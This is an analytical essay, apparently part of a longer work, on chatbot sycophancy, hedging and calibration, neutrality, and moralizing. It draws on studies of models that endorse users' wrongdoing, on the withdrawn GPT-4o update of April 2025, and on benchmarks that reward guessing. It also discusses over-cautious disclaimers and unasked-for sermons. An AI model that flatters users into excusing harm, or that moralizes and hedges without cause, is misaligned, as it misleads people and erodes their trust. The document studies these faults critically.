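Readers also can't discount flattery they don't notice. Stanford University's (2026) account of research by Cheng and colleagues describes a user who asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model's reply called the behaviour "unconventional" and attributed it to "a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The reply has no exclamation mark, doesn't compliment the question and reads like an assessment, but it excuses the lying. Participants in the experiments rated flattering and critical replies as equally objective.

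The defence therefore works for fixed formulas but little else. Even formulaic praise is as uninformative as that of the assistant that praised nearly every business plan.

### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with people, using 11,587 queries in three sets. The models included GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. Another language model judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, and the researchers checked its judgments against those of human readers.

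The first set contained 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered. The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and the figure for this set in the main text is 48%. The 48% appears to be a gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase, because people endorsed the user in 39% of their answers and The Decoder reports that individual models exceeded this by 38 to 55 percentage points. The average model would then have endorsed the user in about 87% of its answers, more than twice as often as people did.

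These rates exclude replies that took no explicit side. The median model gave only 885 clear-cut replies to the 3,027 questions, so the comparison uses less than a third of its output. When Cheng and colleagues also counted the other replies, the gap was in the same direction for nearly every model.

The second set came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues selected 2,000 posts in which the community had blamed the writer. The models took the writer's side in 51% of them. The human figure is 0% only because the researchers chose the posts that way. A model that picked verdicts at random would also side with about half of these writers, so this result alone doesn't show whether the models are biased towards users or just judge poorly. The advice questions are better evidence of bias, because people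 and models answered the same ones.

The third set had 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts. In one, the writer proposed to copy a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submit it. Across the set, the models endorsed the act in 47% of their clear-cut replies.

### What it does to the people who receive it

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, each comparing replies that endorsed a person's conduct with replies that disapproved of it. In studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts taken from Reddit, where the community had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply, wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, and rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologizing. In study 3, participants recalled a real conflict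 of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

| Study | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a: imagined conflict, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| 2b: imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| 3: own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

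The figures show the difference, on scales from 1 to 7, between the effects of endorsing and disapproving replies. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views about them. But the effects did not disappear after a single conversation with a stranger's chatbot.

The messages participants wrote showed a similar pattern. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one. This may be because the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues treat both findings as exploratory.

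In studies 2a and 3, participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the system again for similar questions. They also trusted it more. Telling participants in study 2b that the reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it, but didn't protect them from its effect on their judgement. The effect was stronger among those who saw the adviser as objective.

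Excessive agreement is the clearest value failure among complaints about tone, because it would still be wrong if the user liked it. Participants liked the replies that left them less inclined to apologize in conflicts where outside observers thought they should.

### The same verdict in warm and neutral words

Study 2a is the most relevant to tone because it varied style separately from content. In one of its conflicts, a man told his parents at Christmas, in his brother's house, that his wife was six weeks pregnant. The news spread to his sister-in-law, who had miscarried three weeks earlier. Participants read one of four kinds of reply.

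| | Neutral wording | Warm wording |
|---|---|---|
| Takes his side | Tells him he is not in the wrong and was thoughtful | Opens with "Hey there" and tells him he is definitely not in the wrong and showed a lot of empathy |
| Blames him | Tells him he is in the wrong and showed a lack of consideration | Opens with "Hey there", promises honesty "as a friend would", and tells him he was in the wrong |

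The verdict had the large effects shown above. The wording did not significantly affect whether people felt in the right or whether they were willing to make amends, and it did not significantly change the verdict's effect on either.

Among replies that blamed the reader, warm wording raised readers' feeling of being in the right by an estimated 0.15 points (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.47), which isn't statistically significant. Changing the verdict raised it by about two points. The data are compatible with a small effect of style, but not with one much larger than a quarter of the effect of content.

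Style had one detectable effect, which was on moral trust, the researchers' term for belief in the adviser's integrity. Endorsing replies earned extra moral trust, but the extra was smaller when the wording was warm. A friendly manner may help a critical reply seem well meant, which would be a reason to keep the friendliness.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing a chatbot's style is unlikely to prevent the harm. If a developer responded to these findings by removing the emoji, the chatbot would still tell the man, in a more sober style, that he had done nothing wrong. The columnists' complaints about exclamation marks and the researchers' complaint about endorsement therefore need separate fixes.

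The experiment does not rule out praise as a cause in the same way. The neutral reply includes "You were thoughtful" and the warm one a similar compliment, so praise varied together with the verdict, and its share of the effect is unknown. Participants also read only one reply, and a warm manner might matter more after months of daily conversation, when it has had time to build trust. The researchers wrote the warm and neutral versions to contain the same verdict, so the experiment doesn't show whether a developer can train a model to sound warm without making it agree more. Ibrahim and colleagues found that such training can increase sycophancy.

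### Objections and a contrary result

*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter about the study by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, appeared in *Science* in July 2026. Meng accepts that the experiments show a causal effect but questions the human baseline. Meng's main objection, quoted in *CONSEQUENCES OF A.I. SYCOPHANCY* (Simanaitis, 2026), is that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people treat each other in real relationships, where they "are also likely to behave sycophantically". For example, a sister might well have told the man with the pregnancy news that he had done nothing wrong. Meng adds that a less sycophantic chatbot could seem less empathetic and less usable.

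The researchers' reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, concedes that no single human baseline is right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. For their baseline, they chose people with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as a neutral source, and they got similar results with paid online raters. They leave open whether friends and relatives would have responded more like the models or less like them. On empathy, they cite study 2a as evidence that a warm style does not account for the effects.

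The reply answers Meng's objection reasonably well. Most people know to allow for friendship when a friend takes their side, but participants in the experiments mistook the models' verdicts for those of an outsider.

A more serious limitation is that the experiments had no neutral condition and no group that received no advice. In study 3, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's conduct as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified, and told both to stay polite and empathetic. The difference between the groups could come from the endorsing chatbot making people complacent, from the disapproving one making them feel guilty, or from both. The endorsing chatbot did behave realistically, taking the user's side about as often as leading commercial models. But reasonable people could favour either party in the study 3 conflicts, so a participant who came away feeling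 in the right was not necessarily mistaken.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the missing group and got a different result. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and how to update a probability. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided without help, some consulted an ordinary chatbot, and others consulted one instructed to be more sycophantic.

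The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and its language was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Yet people who consulted it moved away from their initial leaning, and the choices of people who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than in the group without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot also made people slightly more accurate.

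Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even a biased adviser mentions things the user had overlooked. Their results for a more sycophantic version of the chatbot support this. It reduced disagreement between people less than the ordinary version did, but did not significantly increase it compared with having no chatbot. Undue agreement therefore did some harm, but the useful information in the advice generally outweighed it.

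The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both find that people stay closer to their original views when the chatbot agrees with them more. They differ on whether people would be better off without the chatbot, but only Conlon and Schwardmann tested this. Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks also gave people little reason to defend themselves. Someone deciding how to split an investment can learn from a single counterargument, but someone who has just quarrelled with his mother may ignore it and focus on the sentence that says he was right. Nobody seems to have repeated Cheng and colleagues' experiment with a group that received no advice.

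The studies' findings also conflict on what users want. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred a chatbot that endorsed them to one that condemned them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. Users may like roughly as much validation as chatbots already give them, in which case market pressure would stop developers from increasing it but not lead them to reduce it.

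### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of the update it withdrew in April 2025 shows how a failure of value can look like a question of style and get through a company's checks. OpenAI was describing its own mistake, and it called its explanation of the cause an early assessment.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse.

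OpenAI then tested the candidate model. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy.

The expert testers came closest to finding the sycophancy in GPT-4o. Some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, even though OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. Some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style.

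OpenAI decided to release the model, which had good metrics, despite a few people's negative impressions of it. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

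OpenAI says that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A user who merely disliked being called brilliant had a complaint about taste, but one whom the model encouraged to act in anger was badly served, and may not have complained.

OpenAI afterwards promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. In effect, it decided that experienced testers' complaints about tone deserve investigation before anyone treats them as matters of taste.

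Researchers still dispute how much user preferences are to blame for sycophancy. Meng calls it a predictable by-product of training on those preferences, while a later study of how it emerges in training is titled *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026).

### The complaint that GPT-5 was cold

Four months later, in August 2025, OpenAI received the opposite complaint when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that users campaigning under the hashtag #keep4o described the newer models as "cold", "robotic" and "soulless", and that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying customers. The campaign revived in early 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would also withdraw GPT-4o from the service that outside developers use.

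Tone was only part of the complaint. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign and found that 402 (27%) showed signs of attachment to the model, such as treating it as a companion. Other users had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around its output, and one called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. Experiences with GPT-4o made up 15%, and opinions about how OpenAI had handled the matter made up another 15%.

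*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), an exploratory study of the first reactions, emphasizes attachment, arguing that people who treat a model as a partner experience its forced replacement as the end of a relationship. All these studies drew on public posts by people upset enough to write them, so they can't show how the ordinary user felt.

The complaint that GPT-5 was cold could mean several things. A user who only missed the friendly wording had a complaint about taste, and the warmth control that OpenAI added in December 2025 would probably have settled it. A business that lost a tool overnight had a complaint about lack of notice, which would have been just as fair if GPT-5 had been friendlier. But some people may have missed being told that they were right, and restoring that, even if they sincerely wanted it, would have brought back the fault of agreeing too readily.

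Some evidence suggests that GPT-5 still took the user's side. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. On the requests for personal advice, these two each endorsed the user in about 91% of their clear-cut replies. On the harmful acts, GPT-5 had the lower rate, 57% compared with 67%, though it took a clear side in only 502 replies. A model can evidently seem cold to its users and still tell them that they did nothing wrong. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* measured whether the newer models were less empathetic, a claim that its authors believed nobody had tested, and concluded that empathy had not changed.

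The two episodes also show that the number of complaints about a model is a poor guide to what is wrong with it. In April, early users liked a model that OpenAI later judged unsafe to leave running. In August, many users protested against a model whose manner had changed far more than its tendency to agree.

### How much recent models agree and praise

Recent models seem much less prone to one part of the problem, giving up a correct answer under pressure. *Don't Blame The Preferences* calls this regressive sycophancy and measures it by asking a factual question, objecting to the correct answer and counting how often the model switches to a wrong one. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran older tests of this general kind on four models with several prompting methods, and found no sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations of test, model and prompt. The paper sensibly interprets this as a sign that the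 tests have become too easy for current models. *SPINE* (2026) uses a harder test, in which the pressure continues over many turns.

Agreement with users about their own conduct has been harder to eliminate. *Narration-of-Thought* also tested ten posts in which Reddit users had blamed the writer. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the writer's framing of the conflict in half of them. Ten posts are far too few for a reliable rate, but the contrast with the earlier zeros suggests that a model can resist agreeing with users' wrong arithmetic and still accept their view of who was to blame for a quarrel.

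Sycophancy seems to have stayed roughly flat over time. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more of it. The ordinary chatbot in their study was about as sycophantic as the market average.

For praise, Vennemeyer and colleagues have produced the most careful measurement. They start from the observation that the same compliment can suit one person and be absurd for another. A five-year-old who gets a sum right may deserve "Great job!", and an engineer who does the same sum does not. Their method compares the quality of the user's contribution with what one would expect from that user, and estimates how much praise the difference warrants:

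excess praise = observed praise − warranted praise, or zero if the result is negative

In an invented example, "Great job!" scores 0.5 for intensity, and the sum warrants 0.6 for the child and 0.1 for the engineer. The excess is 0.4 for the engineer and zero for the child, because a model is never penalized for praising less than is warranted.

By this measure, 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 15.1% from GPT-5.4 contained excessive praise, compared with 29.0% for Qwen3 30B and 32.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. These figures do not cover the flagship models released in the second half of 2026. The rates also differed greatly between subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised too much in 0.3% of replies about chemistry, 1.3% of those about economics and 41.9% of those about moral reasoning. GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9% of replies about moral reasoning.

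How much praise is too much is still partly a matter of taste. Vennemeyer and colleagues accept that norms of praise differ between cultures, and their method lets others change the threshold. They asked two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years of classroom experience, to mark which replies were excessive. The teachers did not always agree with each other or with the researchers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.58 with each other and averaged 0.45 with the researchers.

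The difference between subjects is harder to explain as a matter of taste. A strict teacher and a generous one would set different thresholds for praise, but neither would expect to give it a hundred times as often in ethics as in chemistry. In chemistry, a user can look up the answer and see whether the praise was deserved. The models praise most freely in ethics, where someone who asks whether he reasoned well usually has nothing to check the praise against.

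## Hedging and the honest expression of doubt

People who say a chatbot hedges too much may be objecting to any of three habits, which can all appear in one answer. For example, a woman in Leeds might ask about inheritance tax on her father's estate.

| What the chatbot writes | What it is doing | What a complaint about it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| The tax-free threshold is probably £325,000, but a recent budget may have changed it. | Reporting doubt about a fact | The doubt is misplaced, or the reader wants it in fewer words |
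| This is general information and not legal advice. | Protecting the developer | The sentence serves the company and tells her nothing about this answer |
| Whether inheritance tax is fair depends on your values. | Declining to take a side | The chatbot should have taken a side |

Only the remark about the budget bears on how likely the answer is to be right. If the chatbot has good reason for that doubt, she is better off knowing about it, even if "probably" annoys her. If it has none, the word misleads her about how much she needs to check.

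The disclaimer would be the same however good the answer was, so it is a formula like "Great question!" If every reader skips it, the complaint is about clutter, which is a matter of taste. The complaint is more serious if the disclaimer replaces an answer, or if repeated boilerplate teaches people to skip the useful warning next to it. Cautionary wording may also depend little on who is asking. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmless safety questions to five open-weight models, including why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. The models gave no fewer safety caveats to users who claimed to be physicians or pharmacology researchers.

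### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident a speaker sounds and how often the speaker is right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* explains it with a weather forecaster, an example adapted from the statistician A. P. Dawid. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Chatbots rarely give percentages, so users have to judge confidence from the wording.

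A forecast can be calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A useful speaker also has to discriminate, which means sounding more confident when right than when wrong.

The same applies to hedges. Two hypothetical assistants each answer 100 questions, get 80 right and hedge on 20. One hedges on exactly the 20 it gets wrong, and the other hedges at random.

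| Assistant | Hedged answers | Of these, right | Plain answers | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges on its errors | 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Hedges at random | 20 | 16 | 80 | 64 |

Both assistants will irritate a reader who dislikes "I think" equally often. But if she looks up every hedged answer, she catches all 20 of the selective assistant's mistakes. With the random assistant, she catches only four, needlessly looks up 16 correct answers, and still trusts 16 unhedged answers that are wrong. Only the random assistant misinforms her, because its wording suggests a difference in reliability that doesn't exist.

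No real assistant could be so selective that it hedges only on its wrong answers. A speaker who is 70% sure should hedge but will usually be right, so a well-calibrated chatbot also hedges on many correct answers. As with praise for business plans, a user can't tell from one answer which kind of assistant they have.

### How well the wording tracks accuracy

Real models fall between the two assistants, and several are closer to the random one. Sadi and colleagues asked their five models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once without a key detail. For example, one question asked which tribe Geronimo led, and the incomplete version replaced his name with "this chief". Two raters then marked each answer right or wrong and noted whether the model had hedged.

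The models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedge was therefore some evidence of error, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40% of the others. But a reader who checked only the hedged answers would have missed three-quarters of the errors. Given one right answer and one wrong one, a reader relying on the wording would have picked the right one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers had told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging.

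The incomplete questions are the more worrying case. The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed which chief the user meant, and 52% of those answers were wrong. Only 27 of these 471 answers mentioned the assumption or the missing detail first. A short "if you mean Geronimo" would have helped far more than a general warning that chatbots make mistakes.

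*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found a closer match when two open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, qualified their answers with "as far as I know".

| Wording | Qwen: share right | Llama: share right |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| None of these | 58.7% | 61.1% |

Both models used more confident phrases for answers that were right more often, so the phrases help a reader tell good answers from bad. The phrases are less well calibrated. Most people would expect a "likely" answer to be right more than half the time, but Qwen's were right 42% of the time. Qwen also used no such phrase in 67% of its answers, leaving the reader no indication of how reliable those answers were.

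A user might learn over time that a particular chatbot's "likely" expresses less confidence than a person's. The user can learn this only if the chatbot uses the word consistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested for this consistency on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a statement by asking the same question many times and counting how often the new answers contradicted it. They then averaged that confidence over all the sentences containing a given phrase, such as "I think".

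Within one set of questions, the averages predicted the model's confidence fairly well. For GPT-5, the typical error was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it rose to 0.26 when Liu and Cohan applied the averages to a different set. The errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12. Confidence also varied little from one phrase to another, and for most of the models that Liu and Cohan examined further, much of the apparent order came from the difference between hedging and not hedging at all. A user who has worked out what "I think" means when GPT-5 answers trivia questions can't assume that it means the same when GPT-5 answers medical ones.

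A chatbot's wording can also depend on things unrelated to the evidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes work by Jackson and colleagues (2025) in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If that holds in ordinary use, a frightened patient would be told less about the odds than a calm one.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. If their wording follows the same pattern, people who complain that chatbots hedge too much and people who complain that they hedge too little could both be right.

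### What readers make of a hedge

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's confidence with readers' confidence in its answers. It measured the model's confidence by the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, which users never see. In the first set of experiments, 122 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

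The models' hidden probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but their written answers did not convey this information to readers. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the right answer had the higher probability about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' estimates ranked the right answer higher only 59% to 60% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

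In further experiments with 179 people, the researchers had the models write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and varied the length of the explanation. Readers adjusted their estimates in the expected direction. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at spotting errors. The shortest version, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", had a median of nine words and served readers at least as well as a long explanation.

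Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence, and found that readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They selected these cases from existing data rather than running a new trial, and the models are now old, but the result suggests that much of the problem lies in what the wording leaves out.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) comes close to testing an assistant that hedges selectively. Its 210 participants read an exchange in which a "Helper" told a "Worker" where to place puzzle pieces, and judged whether the Worker had placed the latest piece correctly. When the Worker's messages were generic, participants accepted 78% of wrong moves. More detailed messages lowered this to 57%, and adding hedges to the messages about wrong moves lowered it to 36%, close to the 30% among people who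 could see the board. The hedges helped much less when a measure of the model's own uncertainty decided where they went, and participants still accepted 50% of wrong moves.

### Should developers cut the hedges that users dislike?

A reasonable argument for cutting hedges is that they make answers longer and harder to use, and that people seem to prefer answers without them. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two answers and choose the better one. Voters tended to favour answers with more confident statements (strength +0.10) and to mark down those that acknowledged limitations or uncertainty (−0.05).

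These preferences are weak, and voters favoured factual correctness about as strongly as confidence (+0.11), so they don't seem to want confidence in place of truth. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that human raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one. That could happen even if every rater cares about accuracy, because a rater who doesn't know the answer can judge a response only by how confident it sounds.

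Removing "I think" from an answer doesn't change whether the answer is correct, but it may change how often the reader is right. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which first-person hedges made people's own answers more accurate, while lowering their confidence in the model and their willingness to act on its answers. Steyvers and colleagues found no such gain in accuracy when the wording matched the model's confidence. Their participants mostly lacked the knowledge to answer the questions alone and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. A hedge probably helps most when the reader has another way to find the answer, as the woman in Leeds does if she can look up the current tax threshold.

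Readers would probably trust answers more if developers removed the hedges, but whether that is good depends on which hedges they remove. Readers of the random assistant would lose nothing, because its hedged answers are as reliable as its plain ones. With the selective assistant, they would start trusting 20 wrong answers.

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) suggests that users lose only slightly more trust in a chatbot when its wrong answers sounded confident. Participants saw answers labeled as high or low confidence and then learned which were correct. Their trust fell more after high-confidence labels, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Learning that an answer was wrong affected their trust far more than the confidence label did. If users behave like this outside experiments, a company that cuts honest hedges gains trust immediately and loses little of it later.

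Training a model to use fewer hedges is riskier than deleting them from its answers, because the model may learn to guess. Many developers use reward models, which score answers during training in place of human raters. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that these were biased against expressions of doubt. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained some uncertainty. The paper also describes a correction that reduced this bias in every reward model it covers, so training doesn't have to penalize doubt.

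Tests of ability push in the same direction. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A model that is 60% sure of an answer then expects 0.6 points for guessing and none for admitting doubt. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model that wrong answers lose points. If a wrong answer costs three points, the same guess has an expected score of

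0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

and the model does better to abstain. At this penalty, guessing pays only when the model is more than 75% sure.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about that research, gives results for two models on a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

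A ranking by right answers alone would put o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors. A user who wants a plain answer every time might prefer it too. But about three-quarters of the answers it gave were wrong.

Telling models the penalty for a wrong answer helps, but not enough. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports a test of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions, with instructions that stated the credit for abstaining. The models abstained more as that credit rose, but when it was equivalent to losing three or nine points for each error, all four ended with negative scores and would have done better by never answering. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that 11 leading models almost never abstained, whatever the stated penalty.

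The researchers got better results with a simple remedy, which was to have each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Judging by the scores, with no penalty stated, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. A developer who adopted this remedy would get fewer errors, but also more complaints about evasiveness and a lower place in accuracy rankings.

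Kalai and colleagues contrast this problem with a purely stylistic habit. If a model begins too many answers with "Certainly", a developer can add one test for that word and train the habit away, because dropping it hardly affects other scores. Honest doubt is harder to protect because expressing it lowers a model's score on most of the leading tests.

Users who dislike hedges are right about some of them. Developers could drop hedges on easy questions that the model reliably gets right, and they could shorten the rest, as the nine-word version shows. People also differ in how much doubt they want to hear about. *Why Bother Me Again?* predicts that users with a strong need for a firm answer will prefer a chatbot that hides its uncertainty. The Model Spec lets the way a user writes override its rule on expressing uncertainty. That is appropriate for deciding whether to write "probably" or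 a paragraph of qualifications, but not for deciding whether to mention a serious doubt at all.

### Neutrality on contested questions

The reply "Whether inheritance tax is fair depends on your values" resembles a report of doubt, but calibration doesn't apply to it because there is no agreed right answer to compare with the chatbot's confidence. Sadi and colleagues also gave their models 100 opinion questions and scored those replies for one-sidedness instead of correctness. That is a sensible measure, but it can't show whether being one-sided was a mistake.

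People who make the same complaint about a chatbot's tone may want opposite answers. For example, a hospice nurse who believes that legalizing assisted dying would put pressure on her patients asks a chatbot whether it is wrong. A man who watched his mother die in pain after she had asked for help to end her life asks the same question. Both get an even-handed summary and call it evasive, but the nurse wanted the chatbot to say yes and the man wanted it to say no.

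A setting that made the chatbot agree with whoever was asking would be sycophantic, and it wouldn't satisfy two users who each think the other is mistaken about something important. Like the doctor who objects to the chatbot helping with a tobacco company's business plan, they disagree with its policy, not its style.

The case for neutrality is that one chatbot talks to a great many people. Other columnists can respond to a newspaper columnist who argues for assisted dying, but a popular model with a settled opinion could push millions of private conversations the same way, and nobody elected its developer. But declining to answer also has effects. It may favour the existing law, and it can make a serious moral question look like a matter of taste. Developers also have to decide which questions count as contested. Few people would want a balanced reply about whether slavery was wrong, but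 there is no similar agreement about eating meat, and opinion on same-sex marriage varies greatly between countries and generations. People who disagree about which questions are contested have different values, so better phrasing won't settle their disagreement.

Some complaints about neutrality identify a fault that people on either side could recognize. Contested subjects include ordinary factual questions. If a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism and the chatbot replies that opinions differ, it misreports the evidence, however tactful it sounds. A chatbot can also apply neutrality unevenly. If it declines to judge a tax rise proposed by one party but criticizes the same rise proposed by another, it fails to meet the standard of objectivity its developer claims. Anyone can test for this bias by swapping the parties' names in the question.

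An even-handed answer can also be useless. If the chatbot replies, "There are many perspectives on this complex issue," the nurse learns nothing. It would help her more to explain that much of the disagreement is about how to weigh a dying person's choice against the risk of pressure on others, and to describe what has happened to that risk in places that changed the law. She might still wish the chatbot had agreed with her, but she would know which part of her view the evidence could change.

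## Moralizing and unasked-for reassurance

Unasked-for moral or protective advice counts as moralizing only when the situation does not call for it. If someone asks how hot the oil should be for deep-frying a frozen turkey, a good answer includes a warning, because a frozen bird can make the oil boil over and catch fire.

Judging when a situation does not call for advice is harder. In *Spielarten des Moralismus* ("Varieties of Moralism"), Mieth and Rosenthal approvingly quote the philosopher Julia Driver, who traces moralizing to "the imposition of excessive values or the excessive imposition of values". Suppose a man asks a chatbot how long to roast a leg of lamb. If the reply tells him that nobody should eat meat, it holds him to a standard that many thoughtful people reject. If it reminds him four times to wash his hands after touching raw meat, it presses a sensible standard too hard.

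The wording is part of what irritates people. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, studied the language chatbots use when they refuse requests as unsafe. The refusals open with an apology but then tend to raise the moral stakes between chatbot and user. But wording can't be the whole problem, because a chatbot that moralizes about lamb is still moralizing when it does so gently.

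Irrelevance cannot explain what is wrong with adding a sermon to the man's lamb recipe. A paragraph on the history of rosemary would be just as irrelevant, but it would only bore him. The sermon is worse because it implies that he has never thought about where lamb comes from, or that he has and needs correcting. Craig Taylor's *Moralism and morally accountable beings* (2005) describes the extreme form of moralism as an inability to see the people one judges as real, morally accountable human beings. On Taylor's view, as Vaccarezza and Zuolo report it in *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2025), the moralist may have the moral facts right and still lack "a certain responsiveness to another". A chatbot that adds the same sermon to every lamb recipe lacks this responsiveness because it takes no account of who is asking.

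Another explanation is that the speaker lacks standing, meaning the right to criticize this person about this matter. A heavy smoker who scolds a colleague for smoking lacks standing because he is a hypocrite, and a stranger on a bus who comments on someone's marriage lacks it because the marriage is none of his business. A chatbot that objects to eating lamb can hardly be a hypocrite, since it doesn't eat, but it does resemble the stranger. It is not the user's friend, doctor or priest, and nobody holds it accountable if it is wrong about him.

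Standing matters much less for warnings than for blame. Even a hypocrite or a stranger may shout that a car is coming. When a chatbot's protective advice is objectionable, it is usually because the danger is remote or because the chatbot presumes something unflattering about the reader. Presumption seems to me the most serious of these faults, because it concerns how the chatbot treats a person.

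### Manners as a moral matter

Some moral philosophers hold that manners have moral weight because people use them to show one another respect. On this view, people owe each other fair treatment and also some acknowledgement that they matter, which they usually give through greetings, thanks and forms of address. A surgeon who operates perfectly and tells no lies still wrongs his patient if he talks to her husband instead of her, because he treats her as someone who need not be consulted about her own body.

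Forms of politeness are conventional. Using someone's first name is friendly in some countries and insolent in others, and neither custom is mistaken. But once a convention exists, people can use it to show or withhold respect, and withholding respect is wrong for reasons that don't depend on convention.

A condescending tone can therefore be wrong without being dishonest. Replying "Stop. Take a breath" to a calm question about train times states nothing false, but it treats the reader as someone who has lost control of herself. Because it breaches a standard of respect rather than spoiling the reader's enjoyment, it is a value failure by the definition used here, though usually a small one. The complaint can look like one about taste because a neutral rewrite would delete the phrase and leave nothing objectionable behind.

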